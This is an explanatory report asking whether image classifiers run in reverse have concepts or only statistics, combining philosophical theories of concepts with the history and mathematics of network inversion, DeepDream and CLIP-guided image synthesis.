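# Do image classifiers that are run in reverse to make pictures have concepts, or only statistics?

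## What would it take for a network to have a concept?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "bird" or "banana". Most are artificial neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers can also run such a network in reverse, a technique called inversion, by choosing a category and searching for a picture that the network would assign to it. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) reported as a surprise that networks trained only to tell images apart hold "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too".

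Some people take this as a sign that the network has learned concepts and understands what a bird is in something like the way a person does. Others say that it has only stored statistical regularities, and that its pictures are blends of its training photographs. Experiments can provide evidence, but they cannot settle the question until it is clear what it means to have a concept, and philosophers and psychologists hold several competing views about that.

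### Classifiers and generators

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. These numbers pass through layers, typically 10 to 30 in the networks that Mordvintsev and colleagues used. Each layer is a set of simple units, or neurons. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a unit as a weighted sum of its inputs and an activation function that turns the sum into the unit's output. The weights are adjustable. The last layer outputs one score, or logit, for each category. To turn the scores into probabilities, the network raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

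Suppose a half-trained network with three categories receives a photograph of a sparrow and gives "aeroplane" a score of 2, "bird" 1 and "dog" 0. These scores convert to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network's answer is wrong. Training reduces such errors. An algorithm called backpropagation works back from the error through the layers and finds whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Here, that raises the score for "bird" and lowers the score for "aeroplane" more than the score for "dog". After millions of labelled pictures, the weights settle at values that give mostly correct answers. This approach is usually called "deep learning", and *The New Associationism* (2026) uses the term in this sense, crediting the recent successes to many-layered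 networks trained with backpropagation, not to neural networks in general.

Nobody specifies what the middle layers compute. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest a rough picture in which the first layer may respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. These responses are representations, which are internal states that carry information about the input and that the network uses to produce its output. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an entire image. Neither word implies that the network has concepts; a state that carries information about the slant of an edge, for example, is also a representation.

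A generator is a system that produces new images, and people usually train one for that purpose. A diffusion model, for instance, learns to remove noise from images step by step, until it can begin with pure noise and end with a picture. Probability theory makes the difference from a classifier fairly exact. Write x for an image. A classifier estimates P(bird | x), the probability that the label is "bird" given the image. Someone who wants typical pictures of birds needs P(x | bird), the probability of the image given the label, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

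P(x | bird) = P(bird | x) × P(x) / P(bird)

P(x) is the probability that an image occurs, whatever it shows. Training a classifier doesn't require estimating it. Every picture in the training set was a photograph, so the network can learn to sort photographs well without learning how they differ from coloured static. Running a classifier backwards was therefore not guaranteed to produce anything a person could recognise.

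### Five accounts of having a concept

Theorists disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the main candidates are mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words, with mental representations the default view in cognitive science. As a working definition, a concept is a mental capacity or representation that lets a thinker think of things as belonging to a kind. The accounts below differ over what a thinker must be able to do, or must have stored, to have a concept. This report follows the convention of writing concepts in capital letters, so BIRD means the concept of a bird.

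On the least demanding proposal, having the concept BIRD means being able to tell birds from everything else. Philosophers such as Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny hold that concepts are abilities, and sorting is the obvious ability to start with, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with both sorting and inference. Freiesleben sets aside what concepts are and considers what they do, which in his account includes deciding with fair competence whether a concept applies to a given object. A network can be tested for this ability by counting its mistakes on pictures it was not trained on, preferably from a different source, including penguins and ostriches as well as bats and kites.

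Many theorists think that passing would prove too little. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, gives the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp boundary between "r" and "l" and so sort the sounds reliably, but can do this without any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists as one mark of a genuine concept that it can be applied correctly or incorrectly, by a standard that does not reduce to what seems right to whoever is using it. Function could supply that standard. If a state has the function of representing birds, then its activation by a toy kite is an error. But it isn't obvious where a classifier's states would get such a function. The people who labelled the training pictures may have written "bird" under a plastic duck, in which case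 their standard differs from a zoologist's.

The oldest view is that a thinker sorts birds from other things using a stored definition, a set of conditions that all birds and only birds meet. But philosophers have found very few definitions that survive scrutiny, and definitions don't explain the robust psychological finding that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people store a prototype, a set of properties that members typically have. Birds typically fly, sing and build nests in trees. A penguin does none of these things but has enough of the other properties to count as an atypical bird. Shea reports that people are slower and less accurate in classifying such cases. A rival view is that people store exemplars, a small number of remembered birds, and judge a new animal by how similar it is to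 one or more of them. Both prototypes and exemplars may be needed to fit all the data.

The matching test concerns the pattern of a network's responses more than its error rate. If the network sorts pictures using something like a prototype, its scores should rise and fall with human judgements of typicality, so that a robin gets a higher "bird" score than a penguin, and its errors should occur mostly on atypical examples. Psychologists usually measure reaction times, but these don't help with a standard classifier, which performs the same number of steps on every picture. An exemplar theorist would also ask whether the score for a new bird depends on its closeness to particular training pictures. Answering that requires a stated measure of closeness, because two photographs can be far apart pixel by pixel but close together as embeddings.

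The account most relevant to inversion holds that having a concept means being able to produce instances of it. It grew out of an old puzzle about general ideas. John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once", and his critics ridiculed the idea of such an image. George Berkeley and David Hume replied that people reason with particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. Buckner points out in *Empiricism without Magic* that this replaces one difficulty with another, since the mind now needs a way to come up with suitable examples. Hume attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" and thought it could not be explained.

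Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), answered with the idea of a schema, the "representation of a universal procedure of imagination in providing an image for a concept". In his example, the concept of a dog signifies a rule by which the imagination can trace the figure of a four-footed animal in general, without being tied to any one figure that experience has presented. The schema for BIRD would be a rule for drawing a winged, two-footed, beaked figure that could come out as a wren or a heron. Kant insists that the schema is not itself an image. No picture of a triangle could be adequate to all triangles, because it will always be right-angled, acute or obtuse, and he thinks pictures of animals are even less adequate to their concepts.

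Two centuries later the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed a similar idea into a theory of the mind. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) holds that people attend to components of what they perceive, store them in memory, and organise them into a frame for each kind of thing. They can use the frame to construct any number of simulations, which partly re-enact perceiving the thing when it is absent. He calls the frame and its simulations together a simulator, and writes that "a concept is equivalent to a simulator". On his view, people understand a kind adequately once they can simulate it to the degree their culture expects. He names Kant's schemata as a comparable idea. As part of his evidence, he cites findings that damage to visual areas of the brain disrupts conceptual processing of categories that people know mainly by sight, such as birds. The strong form of the theory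 has not held up so well. Shea cites patients who lack the motor abilities and motor activity that normally accompany thinking about a hammer, but can still name a pictured tool and say what it is for.

On this account, the test for the network is whether it can produce pictures of birds, and both Kant and Barsalou imply that one good picture is not enough. The network needs a procedure that yields many birds, varying in species, posture and viewpoint, and going beyond the examples in the training set. The pictures could be sketchy, since Barsalou insists that human simulations are also partial and often distorted. But if the variety, or the look of a bird, came from somewhere other than the classifier, that would be a serious objection to crediting the classifier with the concept. A simulator in the full sense also covers sound, touch, movement and feeling, so a network that handles only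 pictures could at best have the visual part of one.

Inferential accounts treat knowing what follows from something's being a bird as central to having the concept BIRD. A creature might be able to sort and imagine birds without knowing this. Shea's example is a standing disposition to infer "x is a mammal" from "x is a whale"; the counterpart for BIRD would be to conclude that the thing hatched from an egg, has feathers, and may well fly away. In the version psychologists call the theory theory, a concept works like a term in a scientific theory, and people know of hidden causes behind the surface features. The best evidence for this version comes from cases where an animal's appearance doesn't match its kind. Children say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. A prototype cannot explain this, because by then the animal shares more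 properties with cats than with skunks.

A network could be tested on the same kind of case. It would be told that an animal hatched from a bird's egg and that a surgeon then altered it to resemble a squirrel, and the test would be whether its answer depends on the animal's history or its appearance. Only networks that can take in the history and output something besides a category name could be tested this way. Inferential accounts also have their own problem. If everything a person believes about birds is part of the concept, then an ornithologist and a child do not share one, and a person's concept changes whenever their beliefs about birds do. A common reply is that only a few inferences are central. In an example from developmental psychology, someone who grasps division has to understand that repeatedly dividing a quantity never brings it to zero, but there is no agreed list of such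 inferences for BIRD.

The most demanding account requires that a thinker be able to combine a concept with others. Gareth Evans called this the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A person who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for every other thing b they can think about. Someone who can think that the bird is on the branch, and who also has concepts of horses and of being blue, can think that the bird is blue, that the horse is on the branch, or that the branch is on the bird, however silly the thought. On this view, a state that responds to birds but cannot be combined with other concepts to form new thoughts is not a concept.

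The generality constraint needs more detail than Evans gave it before it can serve as a test for networks. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, separate three questions that anyone applying it must settle: what kind of ability it requires, what it is to entertain a thought, and which substitutions the thinker must manage, and how many. Evans excluded combinations such as "Caesar is prime" and conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that human thought only approximates. People fail a version that is strong on all three counts, but passing one that is weak on all three means very little. A workable version for pictures might use a fixed vocabulary of objects, colours and relations, withhold some combinations from training, and test whether the network can tell a bird on a horse from a horse on a bird when it has seen neither.

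Even a perfect result on the recombination test would leave one dispute open. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that a mind able to think one thing can also think closely related things, and that neural networks do not explain why. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends the reading that they accepted a network could behave systematically, but objected that nothing in the theory of networks rules out a mind that has one thought without the related ones. The recombination test measures behaviour, so it can show that a particular network combines BIRD with other categories, but not that networks of its type must do so.

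### Concepts made of statistics

Some of these accounts describe concepts that consist of statistics, so "concepts" and "only statistics" are not always alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prototype theory gives a concept "probabilistic structure": a thing falls under BIRD if it has enough of the properties that the concept encodes. Anyone who learns those properties by seeing which ones go with birds has learned a set of correlations, and on this theory those correlations are the concept. Exemplar theory is even harder for a sceptic to answer, because saying that a network merely keeps traces of its training pictures and compares new ones with them comes close to what exemplar theorists say about people. According to Shea's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can learn a new category by working out a rule on one or two features, or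 more automatically, by weighing many features in parallel.

The other accounts specify what a state must do and mostly leave open how it came about. The generality constraint, for example, allows a recombinable representation to come from correlations. A Kantian would object that the mind's contribution cannot all come from experience. Barsalou also denies that a simulator is just a collection of sense impressions, since he expects strong genetic constraints on how it forms. But a network is not a blank slate either, because its designers choose how the units connect and how the weights start out.

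In a 2022 paper, Freiesleben and his colleagues argued that networks represent conditional probabilities and nothing more. In later work he still holds that classifiers approximate these probabilities, but says that they probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones as a means of doing so. Estimating P(bird | x) is the task a classifier is trained to perform, and many different internal arrangements could perform it, so knowing the task doesn't settle whether the classifier has concepts.

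The sceptic can fairly ask which statistics the network has learned. Blue sky and thin branches are common in photographs labelled "bird", and a network that relied on them would estimate P(bird | x) quite well as long as the photographs kept coming from the same source. It would have learned something about photographs of birds. A prototype made up of beaks, feathers and wings is just as statistical, but its regularities are about birds, and they still hold when the bird is standing on a kitchen table. The correctness condition bears on this difference too, because a high "bird" score for an empty sky is a mistake no matter how often the sky in other photographs has had a bird in it.

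Some of the disagreement is about what "concept" means. Researchers who study the insides of networks now use the word in a less demanding sense than any of the five accounts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for a coherent, reusable unit of information in a network, which need not match any category that people can name. A unit that is active for birds, inactive otherwise, and able to shift the output when an experimenter changes it would be enough. A network that "contains the concept of a bird" in this sense may or may not be able to draw inferences about birds or combine the concept freely with that of a horse.

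There is no reason to expect the five tests to give the same result, even for people. The prototype of a pet is something like a dog or a cat and that of a fish is something like a trout, yet the prototype of a pet fish is closer to a goldfish. Prototypes therefore do not combine in the simple way that the generality constraint seems to require. Many theorists have concluded that a concept involves several kinds of structure, each suited to a different job. The philosopher Edouard Machery concludes instead that psychology should drop the term "concept" and speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories separately. Shea keeps the term for the representation that can recombine in deliberate thought, and treats the prototypes, exemplars and beliefs that come with it as information the thinker uses. If a network sorted and drew birds well but failed at inference and recombination, theorists who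 think a concept involves several kinds of structure would say it had part of a concept, and Shea would say it had none. Machery would see no further question once we had listed which tests the network passed and failed.

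## How is a network trained only to recognise things made to produce pictures?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led a machine intelligence team at Google, explained inversion with a single equation in the TED talk *How computers are learning to be creative*. Let x stand for the pixels of an image, w for the weights of the network and y for its output, such as the label "bird". Then:

x × w = y

The multiplication sign stands for the long series of operations that turns pixels into scores. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can try to solve for the third. Recognition means solving for y, given a photograph and a trained network. Learning means solving for w, given many photographs and their labels. Generation means solving for x, given a trained network and a label such as "bird", by looking for an image that the network would classify as a bird.

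Running the network forwards gives the output, y. Solving for the weights, w, or the pixels, x, is harder, because the operations in a neural network have no inverse like the division that solves 2 × w = 6. A computer can instead guess a value and correct it repeatedly. In Agüera y Arcas's example, guessing w = 0 leaves an error of 6, guessing w = 1 leaves an error of 4, and after about a dozen guesses w reaches 2.999, close to the exact answer of 3. Training finds a network's weights this way, and the same procedure works on pixels.

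The network takes in a million pixels and outputs one label, so an enormous number of images share the label "bird". Running the network in reverse means searching for one of these images, and the result depends on where the search starts and what other conditions the researcher imposes.

### The algorithm

In its plainest form, inversion goes as follows:

1. Fix all the weights at the values they had when training ended.
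2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and read off the score for the chosen category.
4. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. This gives, for every pixel, how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, and go back to step 3.

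Training is the other way round: the pictures stay fixed and the weights change.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness a and b measured from mid-grey, so negative numbers mean darker than mid-grey. The network's score for "bird" is 2a − b. The gradient is (2, −1), so brightening the first pixel raises the score by twice the change in brightness, and brightening the second lowers it by the change in brightness. The image starts as plain grey, (0, 0), and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient. The first step gives the image (0.2, −0.1) and a score of 0.5. The second gives (0.4, −0.2) and a score of 1.0, and the third gives (0.6, −0.3) and a score of 1.5.

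The gradient in this example is the same for every image, but in a deep network it depends on what is already in the picture. The computer therefore has to recalculate it at each step, and two searches that start from different noise can produce quite different pictures. The search in this example also has no natural end, since the score keeps rising as long as the pixels can get brighter and darker.

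### From the 1980s to Inceptionism

The method is much older than the pictures that made it famous. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) traces similar algorithms to the 1980s, citing a 1986 paper by Ronald Williams on inverting a network by backpropagation of error and Linden and Kindermann's *Inversion of Multilayer Nets* (1989). In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used gradient steps on an image to find out what made individual units in a deep network respond most strongly. Their networks had learned without labels, so nobody knew in advance which unit, if any, corresponded to which category.

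Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 categories. The network had one output for each category, so they could choose which category to make a picture of. They started from a blank image and added the average training image to the result. To keep pixel values from becoming extreme, they subtracted a penalty from the score, equal to the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant λ. In the two-pixel example, with λ = 1, the search would settle at (1, −0.5), beyond which the penalty grows faster than the score.

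Simonyan and colleagues maximised the category's score rather than its probability, since the probability also rises when other categories' scores fall. The half-trained network gave the sparrow photograph scores of 2 for "aeroplane", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "dog", which made the probability of "bird" 24%. If the search alters the picture until the "aeroplane" score falls to −2, the probability of "bird" rises to about 71%, even though the "bird" score is still 1 and the picture is no more like a bird. When they tried maximising the probability instead, the pictures were less clear.

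Their pictures combined several aspects of a category in one image. Agüera y Arcas's team saw the same effect when they ran a face recognition network in reverse with his face as the target. The resulting portrait showed him from several viewpoints at once, which he compared to cubism. The designers had built the network to give the same answer regardless of pose or lighting, so its output contained little information about which pose to draw.

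Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the target. They took the complete set of numbers that a photograph produces at some layer, which they call its code, and searched from random noise for another image with the same code. In symbols, they minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x₀) is the code of the photograph, Φ(x) is the code of the candidate image, and R(x) is a penalty that is small for images resembling natural ones in simple respects such as smoothness. Researchers call this feature inversion, and call the search for a high score activation maximisation; *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) draws the same distinction. Even at the last layer, where only 1,000 numbers remain, the search brought the codes close together. The remaining difference averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between the codes of two photographs. The pictures themselves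 were far from identical. Reconstructions of a flamingo, for instance, contained several flamingos or parts of them, in different places and at different sizes. As far as the network's output goes, these are all nearly the same image.

Google's Inceptionism post of June 2015 made the method widely known. Arthur I. Miller's *DeepDream*, adapted from his book on art and computers, dates the decisive step to the early hours of 18 May, when Alexander Mordvintsev began writing code. Miller credits him with the idea of keeping the connections fixed and changing the image, but Simonyan and colleagues and Mahendran and Vedaldi had already done this. One of the two modes in the post is also essentially theirs. It starts from noise and adjusts the image towards "banana", while constraining neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

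In the other mode, the researcher chooses a photograph and a layer instead of a target category, and the search strengthens whatever activity the photograph already produces in that layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues phrased the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A cloud that looks slightly like a bird weakly activates units that respond to birds. Strengthening that activity makes the cloud more birdlike, which activates the units more strongly on the next pass, until a detailed bird forms. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produce whole objects. The starting photograph also affects the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

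This mode gave the technique its popular name, DeepDream, and its strangest results. In his first test, Mordvintsev took a photograph of a cat and a beagle and fed in only the cat. According to Miller, the resulting animal had two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and dog features all over its body. The training collection included 118 breeds of dog and only a few kinds of cat. A picture like this is harder to interpret as evidence about concepts than one that starts from noise, because the photograph supplies much of the layout. Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran this mode from noise, zooming in a little after each round, and a network trained on photographs of places filled the frame with architecture.

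The plain algorithm is still in use. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) maximises the scores of networks that sort pathology images into nine or eleven tissue classes. Engineers also use inversion to make substitute training data when they have a network but not the photographs it learned from. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) gives the standard objective for this as a classification error plus a smoothness penalty. Reducing the error raises the category's probability. The search is slow, taking about an hour to make 128 images on a high-end graphics card. But when engineers used inverted images to help compress a classifier's 32-bit numbers to 8 bits, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.7%.

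### Training a second network to do the inverting

These methods all start a new search for each image. Another approach is to train a second network to turn the classifier's numbers into an image in one pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier. They ran training photographs through AlexNet, recorded the numbers at a chosen layer, and trained a new network to reconstruct each photograph from its numbers. Once trained, the new network took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their search.

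Dosovitskiy and Brox scored each reconstruction by its squared pixel error. The reconstruction with the lowest possible error is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the layer's numbers, weighted by how common they are. If the same numbers fit a bird facing left and a bird facing right equally well, the lowest-error reconstruction is a faint blur of the two. The amount of blur therefore shows how much the layer has discarded. The layers had discarded less than most people would have expected. Colours and the rough positions of objects survived even in reconstructions from the predicted probabilities of the 1,000 categories. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had produced sharper pictures from the higher layers, but with the colours and positions wrong.

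A trained inverter also learns about photographs, which makes its pictures harder to interpret. In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained inverters on features that older, hand-designed methods compute from black-and-white versions of photographs. These features contain no colour, yet the inverters often coloured the sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because they had learned in training what colour these things usually are. A viewer could not tell from the picture alone whether the colour came from the features or the inverter.

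The same problem arises on a much larger scale with unCLIP, the design behind OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions. One part turns an image into an embedding, another turns a text into an embedding of the same length, and training brings matching pairs close together. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) describes two networks that unCLIP adds. The prior converts a text embedding into a plausible image embedding, and the decoder generates an image from an image embedding. The resulting pictures are much better than anything a search through a classifier has found, but they are poor evidence of what CLIP has learned, because the decoder was trained on a great many pictures solely to make more.

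### Searching with CLIP alone

CLIP can also take the classifier's place in a search. The usual measure of how well an image matches a text is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A photograph of a dog should be more similar to "a dog" than to "a cat", so CLIP works as a classifier for any category that can be put into words. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) explains how to reverse this. The search keeps CLIP and the text fixed, starts with a blank canvas instead of a photograph, and changes the canvas step by step to increase the similarity. Many artists and programmers have done this since OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. VQGAN-CLIP, a popular version, adjusts the inputs of a trained generator instead of the pixels, so it has the same difficulty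 as unCLIP.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use no trained generator. Their main change is to the thing that the search adjusts. Instead of one grid of pixels, they keep a stack of grids at increasing resolutions, from a single pixel (1×1) up to 224×224, enlarge all of them to full size and add them together:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ))

Pᵣ is the grid with r pixels on a side, and the tanh function squeezes the sum so that every pixel in the image I has a brightness between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the grids at once.

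The finest grid can already express any picture by itself, so the stack doesn't change which pictures are possible, only which ones the search is likely to reach. In the two-pixel example, the pixels can be written as a = u + p and b = u + q, where u is a coarse component they share. The score 2a − b becomes u + 2p − q, and three steps of size 0.1 lead to u = 0.3, p = 0.6 and q = −0.3. The image is now (0.9, 0) instead of (0.6, −0.3), because the shared component raises both pixels by 0.3. In a full-sized image, the gradient for a coarse component is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it covers. The whole region changes quickly where these agree, but in fine static they have opposite signs and cancel, so broad shapes grow faster than static. Fort and Whitaker say that they have no complete theory of why the method works so well.

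They ran 100 steps with a step size of 0.2. At each step they made 32 copies of the image, shifted each at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, added random noise (standard deviation 0.2), and averaged the gradients over the copies. This rules out patterns that raise the similarity only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. They generated a 336×336-pixel picture to leave room for the shifts, and kept the central 224×224 pixels. They also averaged over three CLIP models, though they report that one is enough and that using three helps only marginally.

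Fort and Whitaker used more than one target text for most of their pictures. A search through CLIP often produces a picture with the subject's name written in it, because an image of the word "volcano" also matches a caption about volcanoes well. They discouraged this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, usually −0.3. A negative weight on "multiple exposure" kept the search from superimposing several images, and a positive weight on terms such as "ray tracing" improved the look of the pictures. With these additions they got recognisable volcanoes, street scenes and national flags.

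Their evidence that the stack matters is three pictures from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Direct search over pixels gave a noise-like pattern. Adding the altered copies and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the stack of resolutions gave a natural-looking image. The difference is striking, but they report no measurements over many prompts and show no picture made with the stack but without the altered copies. Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models" (models trained to tell things apart). That goes well beyond their experiments, which mostly concern CLIP, a network that learned from captions, which carry far more information than a list of category names. They also mention that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating, for no obvious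 reason.

### Starting from a stored picture

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (ICLR 2026), D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues get better pictures with a more elaborate search. They represent the image as a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. The search adjusts this network's weights while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. It concentrates first on the layers that control coarse shapes and later on those that control fine texture.

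The full method also makes use of a large collection of captioned pictures. For a given prompt it does the following:

- It finds the stored caption closest to the prompt and starts the search from a blurred version of that caption's picture. The small network for this picture has learned to reproduce it even when its weights are disturbed, which keeps the early steps of the search stable.
- It rotates the text embedding towards the region where CLIP puts images, because CLIP's embeddings of texts and images sit slightly apart. It works out the rotation from the 256 nearest pairs of captions and pictures.
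- It retrieves the 8 most similar natural images, blends their embeddings and keeps the embedding of the new picture close to the blend.

The search then runs for 400 steps. This method took 23 to 29 seconds per image, compared with about 45 seconds for the three-model version of Direct Ascent Synthesis on the same graphics card.

To compare methods, D'Orazio and colleagues generated pictures for 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A classifier called Inception turns each image into an embedding, and FID compares the average and spread of the embeddings in the two sets. If each embedding were a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower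 is better, and two sets with the same average and spread have an FID of 0.

| Method | What it uses besides frozen CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | a generator trained on images | 12.2 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, full method | stored start, rotation and retrieved images | 72.5 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, plain version | random start, none of these | 92.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | stack of resolutions | 121.6 |
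| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | stack of resolutions | 161.8 |

The gap between the searches and GLIDE, a diffusion model from 2021, is large, and D'Orazio and colleagues say that they are not trying to compete with trained generators. They claim that CLIP alone can generate images from text. The plain version of their method is a better test of this than the full version, which begins from somebody's picture and stays close to eight others. With a single CLIP model, the plain version scores 92.7, against 161.8 for Direct Ascent Synthesis. Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the method represents and refines the image. A smaller part, from 92.7 down to 72.5, comes from the retrieved material and the rotation.

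It is harder to tell how much each part of the method contributes. In an ablation on 1,000 captions, removing the coarse-to-fine schedule raised FID from 107.1 to 185.1, but removing both the schedule and the rotation gave 111.3, only slightly worse than the full method. Either the parts interact in a way that the paper does not explain, or the labels in the table are misleading.

FID also cannot detect wrong captions, even if every picture has one, because it compares whole sets of images. The usual check is the similarity CLIP assigns to each picture and its caption, but the search itself increases that similarity. An earlier method by Hamid Kazemi and colleagues, which searches over pixels directly, has by far the highest similarity in the comparison, at 61.4 against 38.6 for D'Orazio and colleagues. Yet its FID of 140.1 is one of the worst. A high score from the network that guided the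 search is therefore weak evidence that a picture is good.

D'Orazio and colleagues ran two further tests of how much the starting picture matters. In the first, they began some searches from the wrong picture, such as a lake when the prompt asked for oranges in a bowl. The requested objects still appeared, but the starting picture influenced the layout and especially the colours, and starting from a neon-lit city left visible flaws. In the second, they generated several images for the same prompt and found that the pixel variance was about seven times that of Direct Ascent Synthesis (0.045 against 0.006). But pixels can vary because the colours or the framing change, so this result doesn't show that a prompt for a bird would yield the variety that Kant's and Barsalou's accounts require.

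### Applying the search elsewhere

Researchers have since used the same kind of search on networks that are not classifiers. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They recorded the internal state that a word such as "Jupiter" produces at a given layer, subtracted the average state for 100 other words, and searched for an image that produces a similar state at the same layer. They then asked another model, GPT-5, to name what was in the picture. For pictures made using the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons, but almost none of the famous people.

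These figures depend on GPT-5 being told which kind of thing to look for. With only four seasons to choose from, a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. Wybitul and colleagues add that people would not easily recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 recognised, and that many others contained written words describing the target instead of a picture of it. Having another model identify the target is enough for their purpose, which was to show that the model's states for words and images correspond, but it would be too lenient a test of whether a network can produce a picture of a bird.

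Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, worked with a model that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to images. They used gradient steps to search for an image that would maximise the predicted response of a region that specialises in faces, and found one with a predicted response about four times as strong as that to a photograph of a face. They interpret such images as "super-stimuli", not typical examples. A classifier's "bird" score may likewise rise well past the level that any real bird would get, so a search for the highest score can end far from an ordinary bird. This is one reason nearly all of these methods add an image prior.

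## Does the picture come from the classifier or from added knowledge of images?

An image prior is an assumption about what images look like regardless of their subject, or a model that has learned this from examples. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on extreme pixel values is a weak prior, and the trained decoder in unCLIP is a very strong one. When a search that uses a prior produces a good picture of a bird, it isn't obvious how much of the bird came from the classifier. Probability theory describes fairly exactly what a classifier can contribute, and several experiments have changed either the classifier or the prior while keeping the other fixed.

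### What classification leaves out

Bayes' rule connects the classifier's estimate, P(bird | x), with P(x | bird), which describes typical pictures of birds. In logarithms, its multiplication and division become addition and subtraction:

log P(x | bird) = log P(bird | x) + log P(x) − log P(bird)

The last term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect which image scores highest. The classifier supplies the first term on the right, and an image prior has to supply log P(x).

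Suppose a classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a sparrow half hidden by leaves, and 0.99 for a patch of coloured static. A search guided by the classifier alone will rank the static higher. But if the photograph is a million times as likely to occur as that static, it is about 900,000 times as likely as the static among images labelled "bird".

A single-pixel example lets us follow the search exactly. It has two equally common categories of image. Brightness follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centered at +1 in the first category and −1 in the second. For an image of brightness x, the best possible classifier's confidence in the first category is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

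| Brightness | Confidence in the first category | Frequency within the category, relative to brightness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |

The most typical member of the first category has a brightness of 1, but the classifier's confidence keeps rising beyond that point, so a search for the highest confidence never ends. The high confidence is correct, because an image of brightness 5, though rare, would almost certainly belong to the first category.

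Adding log P(x) moves the peak back to 1. At that point, extra brightness raises the logarithm of the confidence at a rate of 0.24 and lowers log P(x) at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. Doubling the weight of the classifier's term moves the peak to about 1.17, a mild caricature of the category. Multiplying the weight by ten moves the peak to about 1.65.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) rearranges the same rule to show that the gradient of log P(bird | x) equals the gradient of log P(x, bird) minus the gradient of log P(x). A search that increases the classifier's probability of "bird" therefore moves towards images of birds and away from common images. At brightness 1 in the example, all of the upward push comes from the second term.

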